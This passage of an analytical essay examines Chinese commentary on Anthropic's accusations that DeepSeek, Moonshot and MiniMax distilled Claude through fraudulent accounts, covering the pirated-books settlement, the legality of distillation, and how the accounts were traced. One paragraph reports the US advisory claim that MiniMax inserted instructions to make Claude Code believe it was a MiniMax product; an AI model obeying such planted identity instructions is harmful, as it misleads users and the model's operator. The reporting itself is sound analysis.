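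Wallstreetcn explained that the two courts were applying different statutes. The law in the California case covers only suppliers who might deliberately sabotage or subvert government systems, while the law in the Washington case defines the risk more broadly. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, writing for a two-to-one majority, accepted that Anthropic had no bad motive but held that the broader law didn't require one.

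## The argument that Anthropic also took others' work

The most common Chinese retort to Anthropic was that it had built Claude on other people's work. ChinaTalk repeatedly found the idiom "thief crying thief" (贼喊捉贼), which describes a wrongdoer who accuses others of the same wrong, usually to divert attention. In ChinaTalk's paraphrase, the Guanxin column on Guancha complained that Anthropic had trained its models on data scraped from the internet without permission, then presented distillation by Chinese companies as a foreign attack that required government intervention.

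Deep News used the same idiom and supported it with two remarks by Elon Musk, whose model Grok competes with Claude, and Anthropic's copyright settlement with authors. Its headline credits the idiom to Musk, but neither remark it quotes contains the idiom. Musk's post read "How dare they steal the stuff Anthropic stole from human coders??", according to Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026). Musk also called it a fact that Anthropic had stolen training data on a large scale and paid billions in settlements.

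The argument runs as follows:

1. Anthropic trained Claude on work it had taken without permission.
2. Training a model on Claude's answers without permission is the same kind of act.
3. Anthropic therefore has no standing to complain.

Western critics made the same argument just as readily, and Chinese commentators who quoted Musk were partly repeating an American joke. A Reddit user quoted in Tangermann's *Anthropic Furious at DeepSeek for Copying Its AI Without Permission* wrote, "They robbed the robbers." Another compared Anthropic to a zoo that accuses someone of stealing the animals it had kidnapped from the jungle. In *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, Lichtenberg (2026) found online opinion "notably skeptical". An Indian newspaper used the word "hypocrisy" in the headline of Kanchwala's *You've Stolen Data Too* (2026).

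### What the court found

In August 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and two non-fiction writers sued Anthropic for copyright infringement. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 books that he knew to be pirated, in early 2021. That June he took at least five million copies from the pirate site Library Genesis, and in July 2022 Anthropic took at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror. The order says Anthropic could have bought books, but Dario Amodei wanted to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog".

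Anthropic later grew wary of training on pirated books, though it kept them. From 2024 it bought millions of printed books, many of them second-hand. Its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

Judge William Alsup ruled on each of these uses separately in June 2025. He found that training language models on the books was fair use, an exception in American copyright law that allows some uses of protected works without permission. He called the training "exceedingly transformative" and noted that the authors did not allege that Claude had given any user an infringing copy. He found that scanning the purchased books was also fair use, because each file replaced a paper copy. But he did not excuse Anthropic for downloading over seven million pirated copies and keeping them as a permanent library, and he ordered a trial over those copies.

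Anthropic settled before the trial for $1.5 billion and agreed to destroy the pirated files, according to Fortune's *Anthropic reaches $1.5 billion settlement with authors in landmark copyright case* (2025). Another judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 for each of 482,460 works. The number of works is far below seven million, partly because the pirate libraries held duplicates and partly because only books with a timely American copyright registration qualified. The authors gave up claims over Anthropic's past copying of their books for training, but kept any claims over what Claude writes and over Anthropic's conduct from 25 August 2025. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports several appeals against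 the approval.

Deven Desai, a professor at Georgia Tech, said in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement*, "They should've just bought them." At the average price of $20 that Desai gave, one copy of every listed work would have cost less than $10 million.

The claim that Anthropic took others' work is true for books, and even the word "thief" has some judicial support, since Alsup wrote that Anthropic "preferred to steal" books it could have bought. The claim is less settled for scraped web pages, which Guanxin had in mind. Bloomberg Government reported that when Anthropic settled with the authors, it still faced lawsuits from Reddit over training on Reddit content and from music publishers over lyrics.

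### Where the retellings go wrong

Deep News wrote that Anthropic had to pay because it downloaded pirated books "to train its AI models", but Anthropic won the part of the case about training. Musk's "billions in settlements" refers to a single $1.5 billion settlement, which still awaited final approval in February. The lawsuit concerned books, not the work of "human coders".

A July article on the Chinese financial site 金融界, *我的文字不是AI的免费午餐* (2026) (roughly, "My writing is not a free lunch for AI"), made a different mistake by saying that fair use covered training on purchased books only if the developer made no copies and kept none. Alsup allowed Anthropic's training copies, which were so numerous that the company could not estimate their number, and let it keep its scans of the books it had bought.

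虎嗅网's *Anthropic15亿美元和解* (2026) ("Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement") correctly explains that Anthropic paid the money for piracy, not as a licence fee for training. But it puts Anthropic's theoretical exposure at nearly $1 trillion, by multiplying the maximum award of $150,000 per work by seven million. For the works the settlement covers, the maximum is about $72 billion.

American coverage was also imprecise. Lichtenberg wrote in Fortune that Anthropic had allegedly downloaded books "rather than buying copies and scanning them itself", but it had done both. The article also said Anthropic accused the Chinese companies of violating "corporate law", though Anthropic had cited its own terms of service and regional restrictions. Caixin (财新网) summarized the ruling correctly beneath the headline of *Anthropic以15亿美元和解作家诉讼 创美国版权赔金最高纪录* (2026) ("Anthropic settles authors' suit for $1.5 billion,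 a record for American copyright"), saying that training on the books was fair use and downloading pirated ones was infringement.

The fair-use ruling does not bind other courts, and 虎嗅网 notes that the judge in Kadrey, a similar case against Meta, took a different view. In a July statement carried by the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic's deputy general counsel, Aparna Sridhar, stressed that the ruling still stands.

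### Is distilling Claude the same kind of act?

The strongest support for the comparison with distillation is Alsup's account of why Anthropic used the books. He wrote that the company could have trained its models without them, but would have had to spend more on staff writers, engineers and computing. Anthropic makes much the same complaint about distillation. In both cases, a developer saved money by learning from others' work without asking them.

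Neither the authors nor Anthropic had consented to the use of their work, but lack of consent alone doesn't settle whether that use was permissible. Judge Alsup held that authors can't stop anyone from using their works "for training or learning as such". Anthropic was pleased with the ruling, and a Chinese lab could quote that sentence in its own defense.

Anthropic could answer that its customers agreed not to use Claude's answers to train a competing model, while someone who buys a printed novel makes no promise about training. The difference is real, but it comes partly from how the two products are sold. A company that runs its product on its own computers can require every user to accept conditions, which a novelist can't do. A lab that bought Claude's answers from a reseller may never have accepted any terms.

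On copyright, the comparison is unfavorable to Anthropic. The law protected the books it pirated but probably does not protect Claude's answers, and Fudan University finds no clear precedent on whether distilling a competitor's model infringes intellectual property. Anthropic also paid nothing for the pirated copies, while whoever opened the accounts presumably paid it something for Claude, although, as Yu Dawei argued in Caixin, payment does not excuse a breach of contract.

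The alleged deception counts against the Chinese companies. Anthropic says they used false identities to get a service it would not have sold them. Anthropic knew the books were pirated, but Alsup's order does not describe it as pretending to be someone else. Alsup declined to base his decision on bad faith, because fair use depends on what a copier does with a work, not on what the copier intends. False identities would therefore matter more in a fraud or breach-of-contract claim than in a copyright claim.

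Competition also favours Anthropic, up to a point. Alsup distinguished the authors' case from *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, in which a court had rejected a fair-use defence from a company that used a rival's legal research system to train a competing one. Claude learned from novels but is very different from a novel. A coding model that learns from Claude's code and is then sold to programmers who might have paid for Claude looks more like the product in *Ross*, though the comparison helps Anthropic in copyright law only if it owns a copyright in Claude's answers. The authors also feared competition from large numbers of machine-written books. Alsup assumed that these books would appear, but thought the complaint was no different from objecting to schools that teach children to write well.

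"The same kind of act" is therefore too strong. Distillation resembles Anthropic's training on books in some ways, but the fraudulent accounts more closely resemble the pirated downloads. Both were improper ways to get material for training that might otherwise have been lawful. This is awkward for the Chinese companies' defenders, because Alsup approved the training but refused to excuse the way Anthropic had obtained the books. By the same reasoning, the fraudulent accounts might be inexcusable even if the distillation was acceptable.

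### What hypocrisy proves

Even if the two acts were identical, the Chinese companies would not therefore be innocent, and Anthropic's accusation could still be accurate. Musk's post, which asks how they dare steal what Anthropic stole, presupposes that they stole it. The same is true of "They robbed the robbers". Deep News quoted Musk in the companies' defence while also calling the allegations unsubstantiated, and the two positions are hard to reconcile.

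Musk was franker in a later exchange, reported in IT之家's *又双标？Anthropic指责阿里巴巴蒸馏其AI* (2026) ("Double standards again? Anthropic accuses Alibaba of distilling its AI"). When someone objected that Grok's training data was stolen too, Musk agreed and said that his side at least would not be so smug and hypocritical about it. His reply criticizes Anthropic's manner but does not address the distillation accusation.

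How much the hypocrisy matters depends on what Anthropic is asking for. If it wants sympathy, or says that nobody should profit cheaply from work others have paid for, its own record is a fair answer. The record has little bearing on its warning about lost safeguards, because having pirated books doesn't change how dangerous a model is. American courts can refuse an injunction to a plaintiff with "unclean hands", but generally only when the plaintiff's misconduct is closely connected to the claim, and pirating books has little to do with fraudulent Claude accounts.

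Alsup wrote that Anthropic had "dodged discovery" about other uses of its library and had taken back a spreadsheet showing what went into its training data. This conduct in the lawsuit is a reason to want independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about its competitors. It is only a weak reason to think Anthropic invented the campaigns, since withholding evidence under legal threat is very different from fabricating it.

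### One rule for both sides

A better version of the argument leaves out the idiom and is about consistency. According to the September essay on Huxiu, the stronger party rewrites the rules as it needs to, forbidding others to learn from its outputs while calling its own training reasonable learning. 李 (2026) made a similar point in July in *模型"套娃"引发AI战，中国反指美国窃取* (roughly, "Nested models set off an AI war as China accuses the US of stealing in return"), writing that American companies facing lawsuits over unlicensed training data now called Chinese companies' training theft. This argument doesn't depend on the Chinese companies being innocent, because it is only about which rule Anthropic would accept if the rule also applied to Anthropic.

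Anthropic currently relies on a permissive rule for books and a strict one for Claude's answers. The permissive rule would let anyone train on material they had obtained lawfully. Anthropic would then have been wrong to use pirated books, and the Chinese companies, if the accusation is true, wrong to use fraudulent accounts, but Anthropic would struggle to justify its ban on using Claude's answers to train competing models. The strict rule would require permission to train on anyone else's work. Anthropic could then keep its ban, but it would have needed licences from writers and websites, and so presumably would Chinese developers, who also trained their models on web text.

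The commentators who call for common rules seldom say which rules they want. Deep News calls for "globally coordinated standards" on distillation and the use of data, but proposes none. Fudan University calls for more countries to take part in setting rules, and objects to "security red lines" that one side draws alone. The Huxiu essay is more specific. It opposes a complete ban on distillation because a ban would close off a way for Chinese companies to catch up. It suggests that these companies use prepared sets of questions, collect anonymised material offline and keep real users' data entirely separate, but it suggests no comparable precautions for Anthropic.

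虎嗅网 describes two more concrete proposals, both bills in the US Congress. The CLEAR bill would require AI companies to submit a detailed summary of the copyrighted works in their training data. The TRAIN bill would let copyright holders use a subpoena to find out whether a developer had used their work. Both bills deal with disclosure and leave payment to courts and the market. They cover copyrighted works, so they probably would not apply to Claude's answers. A duty to disclose training on other companies' models as well as on books would come closer to a single rule, but neither the bills nor the Chinese commentators propose this.

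## The argument that distillation is a common and neutral technique

In February, the Guanxin columnist defended distillation itself as well as the companies, complaining that Anthropic had presented the method as a foreign attack. If distillation is simply how developers train models, a company accused of it has not been accused of any wrongdoing. By September, this argument had become central to the Chinese government's case.

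Anthropic had itself called distillation legitimate in the post that made the accusations. In April, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University described it as an ordinary technique that American firms had also used on one another. A Fudan University paper of 20 May, written in response to the White House memo, made the argument more fully. It traces the technique to Geoffrey Hinton's 2015 work, quotes Anthropic's concession, and gives examples of Western researchers who trained models on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT models and of an American company that built on a Chinese model. The paper criticizes Americans for calling it theft when Chinese companies do the same.

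The Fudan paper attributes American hostility to the cost of training. A single training run for a leading model now takes billions of dollars, and companies earn less on that investment if a competitor can get similar abilities cheaply, so they ask their government for protection. That may well be right, but a company would want protection whether or not its competitor had behaved fairly.

The Western examples are Alpaca and Vicuna. In 2023 Stanford researchers made Alpaca by training a small Meta model on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. A Berkeley-led group trained Vicuna on conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online. Both show that the practice was ordinary among academics. But Stanford barred commercial use of Alpaca, partly because OpenAI's terms already prohibited training competing models on its outputs. The precedent is therefore much weaker for a company that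 sells a rival product than for researchers who publish their methods.

### The ministry's statements of July and September

China's commerce ministry first took up the argument on 27 July, after Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable and Scott Bessent had threatened sanctions. The ministry's spokesperson said, in its English text, that the American charges "lack factual basis, have no legal grounding, and apply double standards in practice".

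The ministry offered two facts in support. The Chinese and American models had been released very close together, and some Chinese models already led in certain abilities, such as writing the parts of a program that users see. The first is the Moonshot employee's point about the 15 days and has the same weakness. The second doesn't exclude distillation either, because a student model can overtake its teacher in one skill and still have learned others from it.

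The ministry said that "many" American companies had distilled Chinese models, without naming any. It also claimed American support, saying that nearly 200 startups had asked Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open models and that some large multinationals had called distillation a widely used technique.

These allies agreed with the ministry less than it implied. According to The Standard's *Nearly 200 US startups urge Trump administration*, the startups wanted targeted safeguards instead of a ban on Chinese open models. They were concerned about the Chinese models they used, which is a separate issue from how Chinese companies treat Claude. The remark about multinationals probably refers to an open letter of 24 July, which Nvidia and Microsoft led (Fortune, 2026). The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), calls distillation "a widely used technique"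 but contrasts it with "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models", which it says "raise legitimate concerns". OpenAI and Google signed it, though both had complained of distillation in February. Anthropic did not sign it, but had made much the same distinction.

The second statement answered an advisory that three American security agencies issued on 8 September. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) of extracting billions of tokens from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy. They advised American developers to share intelligence, watch for new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage, and subtly alter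 their models' answers when they suspect distillation.

The ministry replied the next day. Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026) gives the full text in Chinese and English. The spokesperson said that the allegation of "industrial-scale" distillation had "neither a factual nor a legal basis". The spokesperson called distillation "inherently a neutral technical method" that developers everywhere used, and said it helped to spread the benefits of AI to developing countries. In July the ministry had attributed the claim that the technique was common to unnamed American companies, but this time it made the claim itself.

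It also said that American companies' own research reports disclosed "extensive distillation of Chinese models". It accused some American companies of abusing their market position by putting unfair terms, "such as broad geographic restrictions", into their user agreements.

The ministry's threat also became narrower in scope and firmer. In July it promised "all necessary measures" against any action that caused substantive harm to China's interests. In September it said China would "resolutely take countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies. It named no measure either time, but Just Security considers export controls on critical minerals the most serious option. In September the ministry also offered to discuss the matter in the AI dialogue that the two presidents had agreed to hold.

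Global Times reporters Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, complained that the advisory provided no evidence. The advisory is detailed, but some of the detail is wrong or badly worded. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1's release in January. DeepSeek could have used them for later versions of V3, but then the advisory's dates would be wrong.

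### Neutral, common and innocent

The ministry conflates three claims: that distillation is neutral, that everyone uses it, and that the Chinese companies did nothing wrong. Anthropic accepted most of the first two in its February post. The security agencies also accept them, describing distillation as "legitimate and useful". Chen and Li present this as a contradiction because the agencies then accused Chinese companies of misconduct.

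Even if distillation is common and neutral, that doesn't settle whether a particular use of it was wrong. Bank transfers are also common and neutral, and people use them to launder money. Whether a particular transfer was lawful depends on whose money it was and what the sender told the bank. Likewise, whether DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did anything wrong depends on who opened the accounts, what they had agreed to, and what they did with Claude's answers.

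Chinese officials appear to have accepted in private that a standard technique can be part of wrongdoing. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published in November, describes talks in Chengdu in July at which US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators that collecting American models' output could in some cases amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique but said it was open to acting where the conduct did amount to theft, though it made no concrete commitments. The account of the Chinese reply rests on one unnamed American official, and China's internet regulator did not respond to Reuters.

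The first two claims are still good reasons to object to the word "attack" and to any law that would forbid distillation outright. If many developers quietly break one another's terms, that is also a reason to ask why Washington pursues only the Chinese ones. A company that broke the rules can still deserve an answer to that question, which is about whether punishing it would be fair.

The claim that distillation is neutral also needs some qualification. A student model depends on a teacher model that someone has to pay to develop. In a November 2024 paper that Reuters reviewed, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University warned that heavy reliance on distillation could stifle original innovation and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs. Beijing also has an interest in the method. Government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for Chinese manufacturers,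 though they don't tell companies to distil American models.

### Denying it and defending it

CSET notes in the introduction to its translation that the ministry's July statement flatly denies that Chinese companies have distilled American models, but also argues that distillation is widespread in both countries. These two positions may be inconsistent.

Strictly speaking, a Chinese developer can call distillation common and deny having distilled Claude without contradicting itself. A practice can be common even if a particular company has never engaged in it, and a developer can distil its own large models, or somebody else's open ones, without using Claude. Lawyers often argue in the alternative in the same way, denying that a client did something while maintaining that it would have been legal.

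The ministry denied less than CSET's summary suggests. The spokesperson did not say in either statement that no Chinese company had trained on the outputs of an American model. In July, the spokesperson said the charges lacked evidence. In September, the spokesperson denied "industrial-scale" distillation with the phrase 于事无凭, which means roughly that nothing proves the facts. In the same statement, the spokesperson objected to American threats of sanctions over Chinese companies' "distillation activities", this time without putting the term in quotation marks or calling the activities "so-called". The term could refer to distillation in general, but it would be an odd choice if the alleged distillation had never happened.

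The ministry's argument that distillation is common makes it harder to believe that the accused companies abstained. If developers all over the world distil, Chinese developers presumably do so too, and the best American models are the obvious choice of teacher model.

Chinese researchers have described the practice in print. The Shanghai Jiao Tong team selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba's own researchers reported in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found military researchers training on outputs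 from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

This evidence rules out a blanket denial, especially by Alibaba, which the September advisory names. But it does not confirm Anthropic's February allegations. The two Qwen projects used OpenAI's models, one on a very small scale, and the military researchers did not work for the accused companies.

The Fudan paper is similarly uneven. It argues that distillation cannot supply the innovations that matter, such as DeepSeek's methods for processing long texts efficiently. Yet it also says American restrictions may cause "a gap in the supply of high-quality synthetic data", which implies that someone has been relying on that supply.

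The position would be consistent if it held that Chinese companies distil as everyone does, and that Washington has not proved any of them did so unlawfully. The ministry has come close to saying this, but saying it outright would mean admitting that the companies trained on models whose terms forbid it, when the companies themselves have admitted nothing.

### Do American companies distil Chinese models?

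The Fudan paper's main example is Composer 2, which the American coding tool Cursor launched in March 2026 and promoted as "frontier-level at coding". Developers soon found the internal name "kimi-k2p5-rl" in its responses, and Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger admitted that the company had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor had not mentioned Kimi at the launch, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*.

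Cursor made Composer 2 by further training Kimi K2.5, whose weights Moonshot had released for anyone to download. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes continued pretraining (more of the text prediction from which a model first learns) on material close to the model's intended use, followed by reinforcement learning. Composer 2 is therefore Kimi K2.5 with altered parameters. This was not distillation, because distillation does not give a developer the teacher's parameters.

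Cursor started with Moonshot's entire Kimi model, so in one respect it took far more from Moonshot than anyone could take from Claude through an account. Cursor's Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 had gone into the Kimi base, but that quarter produced most of a general model's knowledge.

The difference is that Moonshot had offered its model. In a post reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor, said it was "proud to see Kimi-k2.5 provide the foundation", and explained that Cursor used the model through a hosting company, Fireworks AI, under "an authorized commercial partnership". Cursor can be faulted for not crediting Kimi, though others have little standing to complain if Moonshot was content. Kimi's licence requires companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue from a product to display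 the model's name prominently.

The ministry could have used better examples. In July the American company Thinking Machines released Inkling, a model it had pretrained itself. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company used data generated by open models, including Kimi K2.5, in the final training phase. According to the researcher Sebastian Raschka, the company used this data for the first round of fine-tuning, and most of the computing in the final phase went into reinforcement learning. Windows Report's *NVIDIA’s New OpenReasoning-Nemotron Models Make Advanced AI Reasoning Open to Everyone* describes how Nvidia distilled its OpenReasoning-Nemotron models from a version of DeepSeek's R1. *Models Don't Have Passports*, a paper from Cisco, finds from public documentation that Nvidia built some other Nemotron models directly on the weights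 of Alibaba's Qwen, which is a different technique from distillation.

So at least two American companies have distilled Chinese models, and the ministry's countercharge is true to that extent. It is hard to say whether "many" have done so, because the ministry did not provide a list.

To show a double standard, however, the ministry would need an American company that had used false accounts to train on a closed Chinese model against its owner's terms, as Anthropic alleges was done to its own models, and nobody has named one. DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly allows distillation. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an essay from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, says Inkling's developer likewise "had a legal path". The ministry also complains that American companies restrict access to their models while China shares its own. Many American users have reason to be grateful for China's sharing,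 but a company doesn't gain a right to a competitor's product by giving away its own.

The charge of a double standard is fair against one part of the September advisory. The agencies list GPT-oss-20b alongside Claude and GPT-5 among the models that Moonshot allegedly distilled, but OpenAI released GPT-oss-20b for anyone to download and build on. If Thinking Machines may train on Kimi's outputs, Moonshot may surely train on that model's. Including it in the list confuses ordinary practice with wrongdoing, as the ministry objects.

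### The law

No American statute forbids distillation as such, and Reuters states that it is not illegal. The ministry's claim that the accusations have no legal basis is weaker, because distillation can be lawful or unlawful depending on how the developer gets the data.

Breach of contract is the most straightforward claim, at least against a lab that accepted the terms itself and did not buy Claude's answers from a reseller. The ministry replies that the terms are unfair. It calls them 霸王条款 ("overlord clauses"), a common Chinese expression for one-sided conditions that a powerful seller imposes. Its example, the geographic restrictions, is relevant to Anthropic's refusal to serve China but not to the rule against training competitors, which also applies to American customers. Openly objecting to a contract that a company considers unfair is also easier to defend than signing up under a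 false name.

Copyright probably won't help Anthropic, because a model's answers have no human author. Just Security calls it a "novel question" whether outputs extracted on a large scale would qualify as trade secrets. A trade secret has to be secret, and Claude gives its answers to every paying customer. The reasoning traces that Moonshot allegedly tried to reconstruct would be a better candidate, to the extent that Anthropic keeps them hidden.

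Defenders of distillation can also call it reverse engineering, which American trade secret law expressly permits and Chinese courts accept. On this view, a developer who questions Claude and learns from the replies is like a manufacturer who buys a competitor's machine and takes it apart to see how it works. The comparison is reasonable, and perhaps even generous to Anthropic, since the developer never sees inside Claude. But the manufacturer must have obtained the machine honestly. The same American law counts misrepresentation as an improper way to acquire a secret, and using fraudulent accounts would seem to fit that description.

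Volume may matter as well. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court considered a bot that had collected millions of insurance quotes from a public website. Anyone could lawfully look up a single quote, but the court held that taking so many could still be improper, because together they revealed much of the secret database behind them. A court might apply the same reasoning to 16 million exchanges with Claude, or it might decide that a model's skills are too unlike a database for the comparison to hold.

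Just Security argues that American computer-fraud law, which punishes unauthorised access, may fit better than trade secret law, because the accounts allegedly used false credentials to get around restrictions. Prosecutors would still struggle to bring anyone in China to court. Benjamin Jensen, a researcher at a Washington think tank, urged Congress in May 2025 to criminalise intentional distillation that breaches a provider's terms, which suggests that existing law does not clearly do so.

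The American government may never have to settle these questions, because the Commerce Department can put a company on the Entity List without showing that it broke a contract, stole a secret or committed fraud. The list restricts a company's access to American technology. To add a company, the department needs only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the company threatens American security or foreign policy interests.

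## What Chinese commentators made of Anthropic's evidence

The legality of distillation matters here only if DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax were behind the accounts, and in February the public had only Anthropic's claim that they were. Some Chinese commentators replied that the charge was unproven. Others said that even if it was true, distillation explained little of China's progress. The Guanxin column on Guancha drew a lesson about privacy from the way Anthropic had traced the accounts.

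### How Anthropic traced the accounts

Anthropic said it had identified the companies through "IP address correlation, request metadata, infrastructure indicators" and, in some cases, help from industry partners who had seen the same actors on their own platforms. An IP address is the network address a request comes from. Request metadata are details about a request other than its text, such as its timing and the account that sent it. Anthropic did not define infrastructure indicators, but the term usually means signs that different accounts share servers or software.

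The accounts that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns and shared payment methods. Anthropic used request metadata to trace them to specific researchers at the company. For Moonshot, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior employees. Anthropic mentioned no individuals at MiniMax, but said the timing of the traffic fitted the company's published product plans.

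Resellers make this kind of tracing harder. When a lab buys access through one, Anthropic may see the reseller's network address instead of the lab's. Any large reseller would probably also have synchronised accounts with a shared payment method, whoever its customers are. The link to DeepSeek therefore rests mainly on the metadata that led to its researchers, and Anthropic did not say what those metadata were.

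One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. If that network served any of the three labs, many of the 24,000 "fraudulent accounts" may have belonged to a business that had other customers. Anthropic would then have had to decide which requests came from a lab, and it could have counted too many or too few. A reader of Interconnects suggested that DeepSeek was better at hiding, and that Anthropic could confidently attribute only 150,000 exchanges to it.

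Knowing who sent a request also doesn't establish what it was for. Moonshot's researchers reportedly used Claude Code for ordinary programming, which would link them to many requests that had nothing to do with training a model. Anthropic inferred the purpose from the prompts, which were repetitive and concentrated on a few valuable skills. To support the charge, both kinds of evidence must apply to the same requests, and Anthropic didn't say how many of Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges met that condition. Nathan Lambert pointed out in Interconnects that Anthropic also didn't say whether the traffic came through its API, its chat app or Claude Code.

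Anthropic wrote that it was publishing "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome". But the post contains no logs, account lists, network addresses, names, or start or end dates for the campaigns, and no error rate for the software that flagged suspicious traffic. Anthropic had some reason to withhold these details, since publishing them would help other labs avoid detection and expose individual researchers. It said it was sharing technical indicators with other AI labs, cloud providers and the authorities. It could also have shown the logs to an outside auditor in confidence, but the post mentions no such review.

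### One company's word

Deep News called the February allegations unsubstantiated, and in July the commerce ministry said that such American accusations had no factual basis. The complaint is fair as a description of what Anthropic had published.

Outsiders could check very little of Anthropic's evidence. MiniMax's release dates are public, but Anthropic did not publish the dates of the campaign, so nobody else can compare the two. Researchers can test whether a Chinese model shows traces of Claude. The blogger ignacyr (2026) wrote in *Being Second Best In the AGI Race Just Got Way Cheaper* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 called itself Claude about 15 per cent of the time. Moonshot had not yet released K3's weights, so anyone testing it had to use the online service, which Anthropic later alleged was passing some requests to Claude. Even a test on downloaded weights could not show who had collected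 Claude's answers.

Reviews of Chinese research papers have a similar limit. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* draws on dozens of academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026, and the Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne in November drew on more than 300 documents of various kinds. Together they are strong evidence that Chinese developers distil American models, but a university team's paper is not evidence of who controlled a particular Claude account.

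The American government later backed the charge, at first without publishing evidence. In the passage PC Gamer quoted, the White House memo of April said the government "has information indicating" that such campaigns existed. The advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI issued on 8 September had more detail than any earlier American accusation, as the Associated Press (2026) noted. It included claims about MiniMax that were not in Anthropic's post. The agencies wrote that in late 2025 MiniMax had distilled Claude and several Gemini models to improve its M2 model. They also said it had used Claude Code for its own software development, and had inserted instructions meant to trick the tool into believing it was a MiniMax product.

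It is less clear that the agencies checked Anthropic's tracing themselves. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* describes prompts in the advisory that ask a model to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it has already given, the technique Anthropic had attributed to DeepSeek. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, Moonshot's targets included agentic reasoning, coding and data analysis, and computer vision. Anthropic's February list for Moonshot includes all of these in nearly the same words. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had strongly championed the investigation. The agencies may therefore have largely repeated what Anthropic had given them about Claude.

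The agencies also described traffic to GPT, Gemini and Grok, which Anthropic could not have observed. That information must have come from someone else, and it makes a general pattern of distillation more believable. It does not show whether Anthropic assigned the right accounts to the right companies, and the faulty dates in the agencies' list for DeepSeek are a reason not to assume that they checked the details carefully.

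A lawsuit would have been one way to test Anthropic's evidence, because the defendants could have demanded the logs. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property compliance told Caixin Global that American companies had lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. That can be only part of the reason, since a claim for fraud or breach of contract doesn't require such a definition. Anthropic may also have wanted to keep its detection methods out of court, or doubted it could collect damages in China.

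No court, auditor or independent research group appears to have tested the attribution. Anthropic's account is still believable, given the partners' reports and OpenAI's separate complaint about DeepSeek. Anthropic is probably more reliable on which companies were involved than on the counts, which depend on how well it sorted a reseller's mixed traffic.

### How much could the data have helped?

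The Fudan University paper argued in May that distillation cannot supply innovations such as DeepSeek's methods for long texts. This is roughly the view that Anthropic's figures explain little, even if they are all correct. The figures for DeepSeek support that view.

Anthropic did not disclose how long the exchanges were. Lambert's assumption of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each may overstate the amount of new text, because each request in a multi-step programming task usually repeats much of what came before. The following estimate uses 5,000 tokens per exchange and compares the result with the 20 billion tokens that Olmo 3, Lambert's open model, was trained on at the relevant stage.

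| Company | Exchanges alleged | Estimated tokens at 5,000 each | Share of Olmo 3's 20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.75 billion | about 4% |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 17 billion | 85% |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 65 billion | 325% |

Even if exchanges averaged 25,000 tokens, DeepSeek would have collected 3.75 billion tokens, less than a fifth of what Olmo 3 used. MiniMax had about 87 times as many exchanges as DeepSeek, so it would have collected enough tokens to matter at almost any plausible exchange length.

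Lambert guessed in Interconnects that a small team at DeepSeek had made the requests and that much of the company's training staff knew nothing about them. The team seemed to be experimenting with Claude as a grader. Lambert thought it extremely unlikely that these grades fed a live reinforcement-learning run, because the access was spread so widely across accounts.

However, Anthropic could count only exchanges with Claude. The NSA, CISA and FBI list twelve American models that they say DeepSeek distilled, eight of them from other companies. If they are right, the 150,000 exchanges may be a small part of DeepSeek's total. The number of requests can also understate how much developers use the answers. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters, in the report carried by AsiaOne, that developers short of computing power were attracted by the chance to reuse the result of one expensive query, since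 a team can keep a good answer and train on it many times.

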